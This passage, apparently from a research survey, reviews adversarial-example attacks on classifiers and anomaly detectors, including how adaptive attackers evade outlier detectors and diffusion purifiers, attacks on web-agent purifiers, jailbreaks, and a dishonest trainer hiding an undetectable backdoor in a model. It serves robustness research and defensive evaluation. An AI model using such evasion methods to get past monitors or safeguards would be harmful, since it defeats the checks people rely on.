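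Defense-GAN has the same weakness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found images that its generator could produce but its classifier mislabelled. A perfect projection would return these images unchanged. The actual search for z is imperfect and changed some of them, so the attack on the complete defence succeeded only 45% of the time.

An image that a generator can produce may still look odd to people. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six attacks that ignore the perturbation radius and aim for natural-looking changes, three by altering colours and three by using diffusion models. In a study with 346 participants, none of the attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. GPT-4o also consistently flagged the images from four of them. A better detector might therefore catch some attacks that seem to lie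 on the data manifold because a generator can produce their images. However, the study measured how modified the images looked, and an attacker does not need to pass that test if no person will inspect the images.

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) splits a classifier's errors under attack into those near the data manifold and those far from it. It bounds the far errors by the probability that an input falls far from the manifold times the largest possible loss, and treats that probability as negligible because natural data almost never fall there. This guarantee assumes a fixed distribution, but an attacker chooses the inputs and can place all of them far from the manifold.

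### Why stepping off the surface is easy

Although errors exist on the surface, attackers can usually reach one with a smaller change by moving off it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) attributes this to the number of directions that lead away from the surface. If photographs with 3,072 values lie near a surface of 30 dimensions, more than 3,000 independent directions lead off it, and the training data provide almost no information about how the classifier should behave in those directions. The paper shows that training on altered copies of the data helps less as the number of these directions grows, because the copies cover a vanishing share of the region around the surface.

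*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that during training, the boundary between two classes first settles close to the surface that holds the images, then bends into shallow dimples that leave each training image on the correct side. If so, the shortest way across the boundary is a small step almost straight off the surface. In the paper's experiments, attacks confined to the surface needed much larger changes than unrestricted ones. This fits what Stutz and colleagues found, because an attacker who wants the smallest change and has no detector to avoid will leave the surface.

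A small step off the surface can also be hard to detect. Suppose natural images scatter around the surface with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 3,000 directions. Their total distance from it is about 0.01 × √3000 = 0.548, with little variation. An attacker moves an image by 0.1 in the single direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. This is ten standard deviations, but it increases the typical total distance only from 0.548 to 0.557. A detector that measures total distance and allows 5% false alarms catches about 37% of such attacks. A detector that measured only the attacked direction would catch practically all of them, but the attacker has thousands of directions to choose from.

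### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, each against up to three kinds of attacker. The first was unaware of the detector. The second knew everything about it, which makes the attack adaptive. The third knew how the detector was trained, but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Each attacker tried to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label with as little distortion as possible, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

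These are the results for seven of the tests:

| What the detector examines | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The image, using a second network (MNIST) | 98% caught | All attacks succeed, with about 10% more distortion |
| Inner layers, using a second network (CIFAR-10) | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | Attack succeeds with 34% more distortion |
| Main components of inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 56% caught, 40% false alarms | Not needed |
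| Feature density (MNIST) | Detector works | Attack succeeds with 86% more distortion |
| Feature density (CIFAR-10) | Detector fails | Not needed |
| Disagreement between randomised versions of the network (CIFAR-10) | 95% caught | 98% of attacks succeed, with about five times the distortion |
| A blurred copy of the image (MNIST) | 80% of wrong labels disappear | Attack succeeds with no extra distortion |

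Even the fivefold distortion on CIFAR-10 was too small to see, but on MNIST the changes that defeated the feature-density and randomised detectors began to be noticeable.

The feature-density results are the most relevant to the manifold argument. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images had a higher density score than the images they came from. By this measure they had moved closer to the normal data, even though the attacker was not trying to evade the detector. On MNIST, the score did separate adversarial images from normal ones. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it works there much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple method that is fairly robust on handwritten digits. An attacker with only 5% of the training data could build their own version of the density score and evade the real one with no more distortion than before.

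Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found that adversarial MNIST digits differ from natural ones in the components that hardly vary in natural data, which seemed to show that adversarial examples leave the data manifold. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to how the MNIST images were made. Natural digits are almost always blank at the edges of the image, where adversarial ones have faint marks. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose images don't have blank edges. An attacker on MNIST can avoid detection by not changing the components that hardly vary.

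They also tested whether confining inputs to a flat surface stops attacks. They projected each digit onto the leading principal components, turned the result back into an image, and gave it to a standard image network. The classifier stayed 99% accurate with 25 or more components, but it was no harder to attack than an unprotected network. The test shows that removing hundreds of unused directions need not remove the attacks. It does not rule out better projections, because a flat surface only crudely approximates the data manifold.

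The failure of these early detectors does not prove that all later ones fail. Athalye and colleagues evaded the local-dimension score a year later, and Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet. Each defence had looked strong because its designers had tested it mainly against attackers who ignored it.

### Diffusion purification after better attacks

Diffusion models describe natural images far better than the methods of 2017, and DiffPure uses them as a defence. In its first evaluation, a defended CIFAR-10 classifier kept 70.64% accuracy under attack at a radius of 8/255, while an undefended classifier drops to zero. But a strong attack requires calculating how each pixel affects the final label through a long sequence of denoising steps. The exact calculation seemed to need too much memory, so the evaluation used an approximation.

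Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, made the exact calculation practical by recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them. They tested 510 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, combining 50 purifications of each image to reduce the effect of chance:

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, earlier evaluation | Accuracy under attack, exact calculation |
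|---|---|---|
| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| DiffPure on ImageNet, ResNet-50 classifier | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure on ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 classifier | 44.4% | 34% |
| Energy-based purifier on CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 6.1% |

The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 small random steps to move an image towards regions to which a model assigns high probability. It seemed robust almost entirely because the earlier attack was weak. DiffPure still adds some robustness at this radius, but it does worse than networks trained on adversarial examples, for which Wesego and Rooshenas list accuracies of about 65% in a similar test.

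The random noise in these defences can make them look weaker or stronger than they are. An earlier attack on DiffPure had reportedly cut its accuracy to 46.88%, but Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they evaluated the attack's images over 50 purifications. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports the opposite error. A first attack left a diffusion purifier with 69% accuracy, about the same as under random noise of that size, because the attack had no usable information about how to change the image. A second attack, which took two days on two powerful graphics processors, left 14.1% accuracy on 64 images by a worst-case measure.

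Purification also depends on which data manifold the diffusion model has learned. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food, accuracy under attack was below 8%. Accuracy was 38% with a diffusion model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, about the same as with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

Attacks that are not limited by the perturbation radius lower accuracy even further. DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, makes smooth, gradual changes that resemble the variation in natural images, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran it against a DiffPure-type purifier, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

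Their own method, TARO, repeatedly adjusts the image to agree with the diffusion model's predictions at several noise levels. One version also uses a model of typical attack patterns, trained on adversarial examples, and kept about 90% accuracy against DiffBreak in a test of only 64 images, in three trials. Their main evaluation gave similar figures, but it approximates the effect of the purification steps, much as the early tests of DiffPure did. When they ran a stronger attack through the whole process on 128 images, the version with the attack model kept 87.5% accuracy, while the version without it fell to 71%, from 88% in the main evaluation. Robustness that depends on a model of known attacks is weaker than what the manifold argument claims, since a new attack may not resemble the known ones.

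The same uncertainty applies to purifiers for AI agents that read web pages. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), the attacker knows the defence and can calculate through all of its steps. Running the attack longer on 20 shopping pages changed one purifier's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points but lowered another's by a further 15, so even a carefully designed attack may stop before it finds the worst case.

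### Can the attacker stay on the surface?

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about outlier detection. Some robots use a world model, which predicts what the camera will show next, and a planner or safety check may rely on that prediction. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) considers an attacker who slightly alters the current camera image to make the prediction wrong in any way. The resulting predictions contained smeared and doubled objects, and a score from the model's own denoiser separated them from clean predictions with an AUROC of 0.89 for small changes and 1.00 for larger ones (0.5 is chance).

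They then let the attacker trade damage against evasion, in four tasks. Corruption here is one minus the cosine similarity between the altered and clean predictions, so 0 means no change in direction:

| Weight on evading the detector | Corruption | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than the one Chen and colleagues draw, which is that the defence holds because an attacker can evade it only by giving up the corruption. At a weight of 2, the detector does worse than chance, yet more than half of the corruption remains. In another of their tests, a corruption above 0.1 was enough for a prediction to count as untrustworthy. When the AUROC is far below 0.5, the altered predictions have suspiciously low scores, which an operator could also flag. But an attacker could probably choose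 a weight between 0.5 and 2 that brings the AUROC close to 0.5 and still keeps between 56% and 86% of the corruption.

Severe damage does seem to require leaving the data manifold, since a badly smeared scene is not a natural one, but an attack with a more specific aim may not have to leave it. Attacks fooled a checking program in none of eight attempts when the target was a completely different scene, but in all five when the target was the same scene with the robot following a different instruction. A plausible prediction for the wrong instruction is also a natural future, so there is no good reason to expect a detector of unnatural futures to flag it.

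*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model to generate altered network traffic records that stay close to normal data. It changed only features that can vary fairly independently, so that the records remained consistent. One of the detectors tested combines Feinman's feature density with the disagreement between randomised versions of the neural network. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 against standard attacks on a small classifier, but between 0.47 and 0.67 against the generated records. The AUROC of MANDA, a detector built for network traffic, fell less and stayed above 0.92 on one of the three datasets.

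Staying near normal data made the attack less effective against the classifier alone. On one dataset, a standard attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 16%, while the generated version cut it only to 66%. When MANDA filtered the traffic first, the generated attack did more damage because it was better at avoiding the detector. Accuracy was 47% under the generated attack and 62% under the standard one. However, Kumar and colleagues altered the measured features of traffic and did not send real packets, so their results don't show whether an intruder could produce traffic that has those features and still works as an attack.

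The outcome in these cases depends on whether some input that the detector treats as normal can achieve the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to ruin a prediction has few such inputs, but one who wants a harmful connection labelled harmless has many, because normal traffic varies widely and the classifier makes errors within that range. The same condition determined whether an informed evader could get past the low-density rule in the four-event example.

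Outlier detection can still help when such an input exists, by forcing attackers to make larger changes or settle for less damage. Its value depends on how much this hinders them. Making an attacker distort an image five times as much helps little if the image still looks the same, but limiting how much data an intruder can smuggle out per hour may help a lot.

### When refusing distant inputs provably helps

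*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that refusing to classify inputs far from the training data can defeat one kind of attacker. This attacker can make a tiny change to an input that moves its features any distance, but only along a random direction. The change does not alter the correct label.

A classifier that must always answer fails against this attacker, however well separated the classes are. If a ball in feature space is large enough, moving its centre to any ordinary input hardly changes which points it contains. The classifier must label every point in the ball, so at least one label covers no more than half of it. For an input whose correct label is that one, a random point in the ball around it gets a different label with probability at least close to one half. The attacker can reach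 that point if it lies in the permitted direction.

Now let the classifier give an input the label of its nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and abstain otherwise. The attacker succeeds only by passing within τ of a training example from another class. If the nearest such example is at distance r, a random line in n dimensions comes that close to any one of them with probability at most (τ/r)ⁿ⁻¹. With m training examples,

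$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] \;\le\; m\left(\frac{\tau}{r}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For 50,000 examples, 50 features and τ equal to half of r, the bound is less than one in ten billion. With only 10 features, it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Balcan and colleagues prove a similar bound for an attacker who can move freely in several random directions at once, but it weakens as the number of directions approaches the number of features. A smaller τ gives more protection but makes the classifier abstain on more normal inputs.

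High dimension helped the attacker in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, where the attacker chose the direction of the change. Here the direction is random, so high dimension helps the defender. An attacker confined to a random line almost always ends up far from all training data, but one who can move the features anywhere can go straight to an example of another class, and Balcan and colleagues accept that this attacker always wins. Real attackers have at least some control over the direction. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the feature-density detector on MNIST, they found altered digits with higher density scores than half of the training images.

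## Is detecting an adversarial example easier than classifying it?

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if running time doesn't matter, letting a classifier abstain can at most double the size of the changes it withstands. Many researchers had turned to detection because robust classifiers were so hard to build. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an altered image, while a classifier has to recover the original label.

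The proof compares two error rates. Let x be a normal input with correct label y, and let x̂ be an altered version of it. The robust risk of a classifier f at radius ε is the share of normal inputs that an attacker can turn into errors:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\, f(\hat x)\neq y \ \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } \operatorname{dist}(x,\hat x)\le \varepsilon \,\big].$$

The attacker may also leave the input alone, so ordinary errors count. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

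A detector g in this setting is a classifier that may also abstain, which the symbol ⊥ stands for. Its robust risk is

$$R^{\perp}_\varepsilon(g) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\, g(x)\neq y, \ \text{ or } g(\hat x)\notin\{y,\perp\} \ \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } \operatorname{dist}(x,\hat x)\le \varepsilon \,\big].$$

As in PQ learning, abstaining counts as an error only on normal, unaltered inputs. The detector also succeeds if it labels an altered input correctly without detecting the change.

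### From a detector to a classifier

Given a detector g, Tramèr builds a classifier f that never abstains. If g labels the input x̂, f returns the same label. If g abstains, f searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts and returns g's label for that input. If there is none, f returns a guess.

Take a normal input x on which g is robust at radius ε, and suppose an attacker moves it to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If g accepts x̂, the label is correct, since x̂ is well within ε of x. If g abstains, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. Whatever input x′ the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and therefore at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since g is robust out to ε, it labels x′ correctly, and so does f. Hence

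$$R_{\varepsilon/2}(f) \le R^{\perp}_{\varepsilon}(g) .$$

For example, suppose normal inputs sit at two points on a line, at 0 with label A and at 10 with label B. The detector accepts inputs within 2 of either point and abstains on the rest. It is robust at ε = 7, because an attacker who starts from 0 can get no further than 7, and the region labelled B begins at 8. If the attacker moves 0 to 3.5, the detector abstains. The classifier then searches everything within 3.5 of that input, from 0 to 7. The detector accepts only the part from 0 to 2, all of which has label A, so the classifier answers A.

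Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. A receiver who gets 110 knows that something went wrong. The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message. In general, a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many, rounded down. Normal inputs correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's change to the errors.

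On the line, abstaining can improve robustness by at most the same factor of two. A detector that accepts only 0 and 10 withstands any change shorter than 10. No classifier that must label every input can withstand a change of 5, because the attacker can reach the midpoint from either side, and any label the classifier gives it will be wrong for one of them.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse starts with a classifier f that is robust at ε/2. The detector accepts an input, with f's label, only if f gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. Suppose the attacker moves x by up to ε, to x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so f labels it correctly. If the detector accepts x̂, then f gives x̂ the same label as the midpoint, so x̂ is also labeled correctly.

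Tramèr states this direction for any metric, but the midpoint doesn't always exist. If distance is the number of words in which two messages differ, no message lies halfway between two that differ in one word. Robustness at radius 1/2 then requires only that the classifier be accurate on unmodified messages, and the construction returns the classifier unchanged, with no protection against a one-word change. Midpoints do exist for images under the usual distances.

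Where both directions hold, they show how much abstaining can help. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data kept about 79% accuracy at a radius of 4/255 and 65% at 8/255. A detector could therefore reach about 79% at 8/255, but a detector that did better would imply that a better classifier exists at 4/255, though that classifier might be very slow.

### Fourteen published detectors

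Tramèr used this to check 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021. Where the designers had reported only false-alarm and miss rates, he bounded the robust risk by adding those two rates to the classifier's ordinary error rate. The sum may count some inputs twice, so the designers' claims could be even stronger. He left out detectors reported only with an AUROC score because he couldn't get a usable bound from it.

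The table covers six of the detectors. The first four use scores from the previous section. David Miller and colleagues designed the fifth, and Kevin Roth and colleagues the sixth. Radii given as fractions of 255 limit the change to each pixel value, and the others are straight-line distances.

| Detector | Images | Radius | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier then known, at half the radius |
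|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Local dimension (Ma) | MNIST | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Image components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

If the claim for Miller's detector were true, someone could build a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45, compared with 30% for the best classifier known at the time. Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known, though none of the designers had announced a breakthrough in classification. The margin was usually wide, but in one case the implied robust accuracy was only 7%, compared with 5% for the best known classifier.

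Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues reported a detector for MNIST digits that kept at least 74% robust accuracy at a radius of 8.9. This was plainly impossible, because that radius is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace one real digit with another.

Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and Tramèr treated their results as if they described the worst case. The audit therefore shows that nobody should read those results as worst-case guarantees, but the detectors may still catch the attacks their designers tried. A claim below the limit, such as Roth's, can still be false.

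Certified defences come with a proof that no change within the radius succeeds, so their results don't depend on the choice of attack. Huan Zhang and colleagues had certified a classifier at 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a fast detector with a certified 37% at 8/255. With both radii doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. This agreement is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it. With unlimited time, anyone can certify a robust classifier by checking every input within the radius, so it would not be very surprising if a slow certified classifier did far better than the fast ones.

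### The comparison today

Classifiers have improved since the audit. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, up from 66.6% for the leader in March 2021. Its designers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. The best RobustBench result on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, was 42.66%.

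These figures come from attacks rather than proofs, so a stronger attack could lower them. Another CIFAR-10 classifier scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard attacks but 73.10% against a stronger one.

Two of the old detector claims imply classifiers more robust than any CIFAR-10 classifier now on the leaderboard. Lee's detector implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at a radius of 10/255, and one by Yingzhen Li and colleagues implies 80% at 13/255. The leaderboard uses a smaller radius, and increasing the radius can only lower robust accuracy.

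Robust classifiers are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust classifiers averaged 53.44% accuracy under attack and 87.49% on unaltered images, where ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design scored about 7.6 percentage points higher. On ImageNet at 4/255, the robust classifiers averaged 46.69% under attack and scored about 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ones on unaltered images.

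Abstaining does not remove this trade-off. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that in certain tasks, any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have a high robust risk at some radius ε. By Tramèr's reduction, a detector with the same ordinary accuracy has at least that risk at radius 2ε. (Tramèr's text has ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

Conversely, an operator could in principle turn today's best CIFAR-10 classifier into a detector with about 74% robust accuracy at 16/255, but the detector would raise false alarms on at least 20% of unaltered images. The classifier labels 93.68% of these images correctly but only 73.71% robustly, and the detector would abstain on every image labeled correctly but not robustly.

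### Where the reduction does not apply

The classifier in Tramèr's proof could never run in practice. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ candidates to search. Faster searches exist, but they may miss the inputs that the detector accepts. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out problems that have a fast robust detector but no fast robust classifier. Researchers have constructed artificial problems in which, under cryptographic assumptions, learning a robust classifier takes too long, but Tramèr points out that his theorem doesn't imply the same for detectors.

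Tramèr still thinks a slow breakthrough is unlikely, because data seem to be scarcer than computing power. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one simple artificial task, robust classification requires more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. The slow classifier has no extra data or better training, only a longer search when it classifies an input. This is a good reason to distrust the 12 claims, but Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has settled the question.

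The proof also relies on the triangle inequality, which ensures that two changes of size ε/2 add up to a change of at most ε. This fails for adversarial patches, which replace one small region of an image. If an attacker puts a patch in the top left corner and the classifier's search changes a patch in the bottom right, the result differs from the original in two distant places. No single small patch produces that difference, so the detector's guarantee doesn't cover it.

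A spammer who can add words but not remove them causes a similar problem. To undo the additions, the classifier has to search among shorter messages, and it may find one that lacks some of the original words. The spammer could not have produced that message, so again the detector's guarantee does not cover it.

Robust risk measures errors only on slightly altered normal inputs whose correct label hasn't changed. A new kind of intrusion need not be a slightly altered version of a normal input, so the theorem gives no reason to think that detecting it is as hard as classifying it. Rejectron's guarantees for arbitrary inputs don't conflict with the theorem, because they limit errors over a large batch rather than within a radius around each input.

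### Correcting an answer without detecting the attack

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, drop the limit on how much an attacker can change an input and require every party to work in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation. A trainer learns a model from K examples and gives it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. A defender using detection must flag the batch unless the model answers nearly all of it correctly. A defender using mitigation may replace the model's answers, and must flag the batch unless nearly all the new answers are correct. Both defences should rarely flag normal inputs.

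For classification, a designer can efficiently turn a detector into a mitigator, or a mitigator into a detector. A detector becomes a mitigator by passing on the model's own answers. A mitigator becomes a detector by flagging the batch if many of its labels differ from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so the two must differ wherever the model is wrong and the mitigator is right. On normal inputs both are mostly right, so they mostly agree. This reduction is efficient, unlike Tramèr's, but it proves something weaker, because the mitigator may still flag a batch, while Tramèr's classifier must always give a label.

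The argument fails when an input has many correct answers, as when a model writes text. Two correct answers usually differ, so a difference no longer indicates an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind in which mitigation works and detection is impossible.

Each input in the task has a difficulty level k and contains a short proof that k different digital signatures exist. A correct answer is a proof that about k + √k exist. Every training example reveals one signature, so a model trained on K examples can answer inputs up to roughly level K. Normal inputs almost never reach such levels, since each level is half as common as the one below. But every correct answer is also a valid, harder input, so an attacker can keep feeding the model's answers back to it until it gets an input it can't handle. If K is a million, this takes about 2,000 answers.

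Half of the normal inputs are encrypted so that the model can compute an encrypted answer from the input without decrypting it. The attacker can encrypt a hard input too, and then no efficient detector can tell it from a normal one, even with far more examples than the trainer had. The mitigator doesn't need to tell them apart, because it answers every input instead of flagging any. It draws a few thousand new examples that the attacker hasn't seen and uses them to answer inputs slightly beyond the highest level the attacker can reach. This works only if the attacker has considerably fewer examples than the trainer.

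Gluch and Goldwasser built this task for the proof, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary text generation behaves the same way. They see a parallel with AI companies that use more computation when answering to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The parallel is loose because the defender in the proof relies on fresh data.

They also cite a more natural case, in which a dishonest trainer has hidden an undetectable flaw in a model. If the true function is linear, an operator can calculate its value at x by subtracting the model's output at r from its output at x + r, for a random r. The operator never queries the model at x, so a flaw there does no harm.

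The impossibility of detection in the constructed task depends on three cryptographic tools: identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and ties each key to an identity; zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true; and signatures that nobody can forge. The cited encryption scheme, from 2013, relies on the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Learning with errors is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

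In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on lattice problems for quantum computers. The attack works on certain structured lattices, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. Anthropic reported no improvement against unstructured lattices, which the 2013 scheme uses. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice encryption.

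CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential. Gluch and Goldwasser's theorem requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and none of them is that fast, so the theorem's assumption about encryption still stands, although it remains unproved. The short proofs usually rely on stronger assumptions, which the lattice results do not test.

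## Training and testing detectors against attackers who know them

Tramèr's theorem limits how robust a detector can be, but it doesn't provide a way to build a robust one. Designers of neural anomaly detectors usually try adversarial training, which means training the network on inputs altered to fool it. This applies the minimax idea, but nobody can calculate the worst case exactly for these systems, so a detector's claimed robustness is only as credible as the attacks used to test it.

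### Minimising the worst loss within a radius

Let θ stand for the network's adjustable parameters, let y be 0 for a normal input and 1 for an anomaly, and let L be a loss that is high when the network's score is wrong for that label. Adversarial training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|a\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+a,\,y;\,\theta)\Big] .$$

The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause by adding a change a of size at most ε to one training example. The designer chooses θ to minimize the average of these losses. As in a Stackelberg game, the designer commits first and the attacker responds. But this attacker can only move each training example a short way, whereas El-Yaniv and Nisenson's evader could choose any distribution far enough from P. The formula also adds up both kinds of error instead of limiting false alarms to δ. Unlike double oracle training,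 this training uses only attacks on the current network, so the network can become vulnerable again to older attacks.

The formula needs examples of anomalies (y = 1), which an anomaly detector's designer usually lacks. A network trained only on altered normal inputs never learns to recognise an altered anomaly. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes artificial anomalies from normal photographs. It finds a region that probably belongs to the object and distorts a tilted rectangle there, with sides between 5% and 30% of the image's. Only the rectangle changes, so the network also learns which part of the image is anomalous. These anomalies stay close to normal data, where the boundary has to be accurate, whereas those of Steinwart and colleagues could be spread over the whole input space.

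The PatchGuard paper tested its detector on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured products with and without defects, letting the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255. Seven standard detectors had AUROCs of 98% to 99.9% on unaltered images and 0% to 14% under attack. PatchGuard's AUROC was 88.1% on unaltered images and 71.1% under attack.

The artificial anomalies explain only part of this improvement. When Nafez and colleagues applied adversarial training to GLASS, a detector that already used artificial anomalies, it reached 26.7% under attack. PatchGuard trained on GLASS's anomalies reached 62.0%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design. One is a loss term that makes the detector use more of the rest of the image when it processes each part. Removing this term lowered PatchGuard's result under attack from 71.1% to 60.7%.

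### Hiding anomalies and causing false alarms

An evader makes anomalies look normal, while a saboteur makes normal inputs look anomalous, perhaps to halt a production line or to get the detector switched off. Suppose normal scores follow the standard bell curve, anomaly scores follow the same curve centred on 3, and the threshold is 1.64. The detector then flags 5% of normal inputs and 91% of anomalies. If an opponent can shift any score by 1.5, an evader can reduce the detection rate to 44%, and a saboteur can raise the false alarm rate to 44%.

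The AUROC in this example is 98% without an attack, 86% if the opponent alters only the anomalies, and 50% if the opponent alters both the anomalies and the normal inputs. PatchGuard's evaluation alters both, which is why the standard detectors scored far below chance. This test is harsher than any attack an evader could carry out alone, because an evader doesn't control what ordinary users send.

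Testing only one direction of attack can badly mislead, though. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested PRO, which perturbs each input to lower the network's confidence before scoring it. One version, protecting a CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, had an AUROC of 56% when the attacker altered normal images and 11% when the attacker altered anomalies. Testing only for false alarms would have missed the second result, which matters most against an attacker trying to evade detection.

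### A search can miss the worst case

No one can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. PatchGuard's training approximates it with a ten-step search for a harmful change, and its main test uses a thousand steps. The search can't find a loss above the true maximum, so the measured AUROC is an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC. More searching can only lower this bound. Nafez and colleagues tried several other attacks on MVTec-AD, and the AUROC under them ranged from 69.2% to 74.8%. The worst-case AUROC is therefore at most 69.2%, and nobody knows how much lower it is.

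A search can also fail because it optimizes the wrong objective. Video detectors often learn from labels that say only whether a whole video contains an incident, and they score a video by its most suspicious frame. An attack on that score affects only one frame at a time. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) compared this attack with one on every frame, using a detector without adversarial training and a radius of 2/255. On the anomalous videos of three benchmarks, the attack on the video's score left an AUROC of 45% to 51%, while the attack on every frame left less than 1%.

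Adversarial training with the weaker attack would prepare the network for the wrong opponent. To attack every frame during training, FrameShield needs a label for every frame. It gets these partly from an earlier model's guesses and partly from artificial anomalies, in which a distorted patch moves across a normal video. These are its AUROCs in per cent, with an attack radius of 0.5/255:

| Benchmark | All videos, unaltered | All videos, attacked | Anomalous videos, unaltered | Anomalous videos, attacked |
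|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 97.1 | 81.3 | 94.3 | 91.3 |
| ShanghaiTech | 89.5 | 87.1 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| TAD | 85.1 | 77.2 | 50.9 | 30.0 |
| UCF-Crime | 80.2 | 78.7 | 60.1 | 53.4 |
| MSAD | 78.9 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 60.2 |

The columns for anomalous videos measure how well the detector finds the moment of the incident. On TAD, the detector does no better than chance at this even without an attacker, although it scores 85% on all videos. Two stronger attacks lowered the results for all videos by a further 1.5 to 7.2 percentage points on the three benchmarks where Nafez and colleagues tried them.

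The radius is also very small, at half a brightness step. Training with a radius of 1/255 or 2/255 on ShanghaiTech reduced performance on unaltered videos almost to chance, even with correct labels for every frame.

### Principles for adaptive tests

More than thirty published defences against adversarial examples failed when other researchers examined them, by the count of Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*. Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors were early cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew lessons from such failures in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry added more in 2020, after defeating thirteen defences whose designers had mostly tried to test them adaptively. Their main principles are these:

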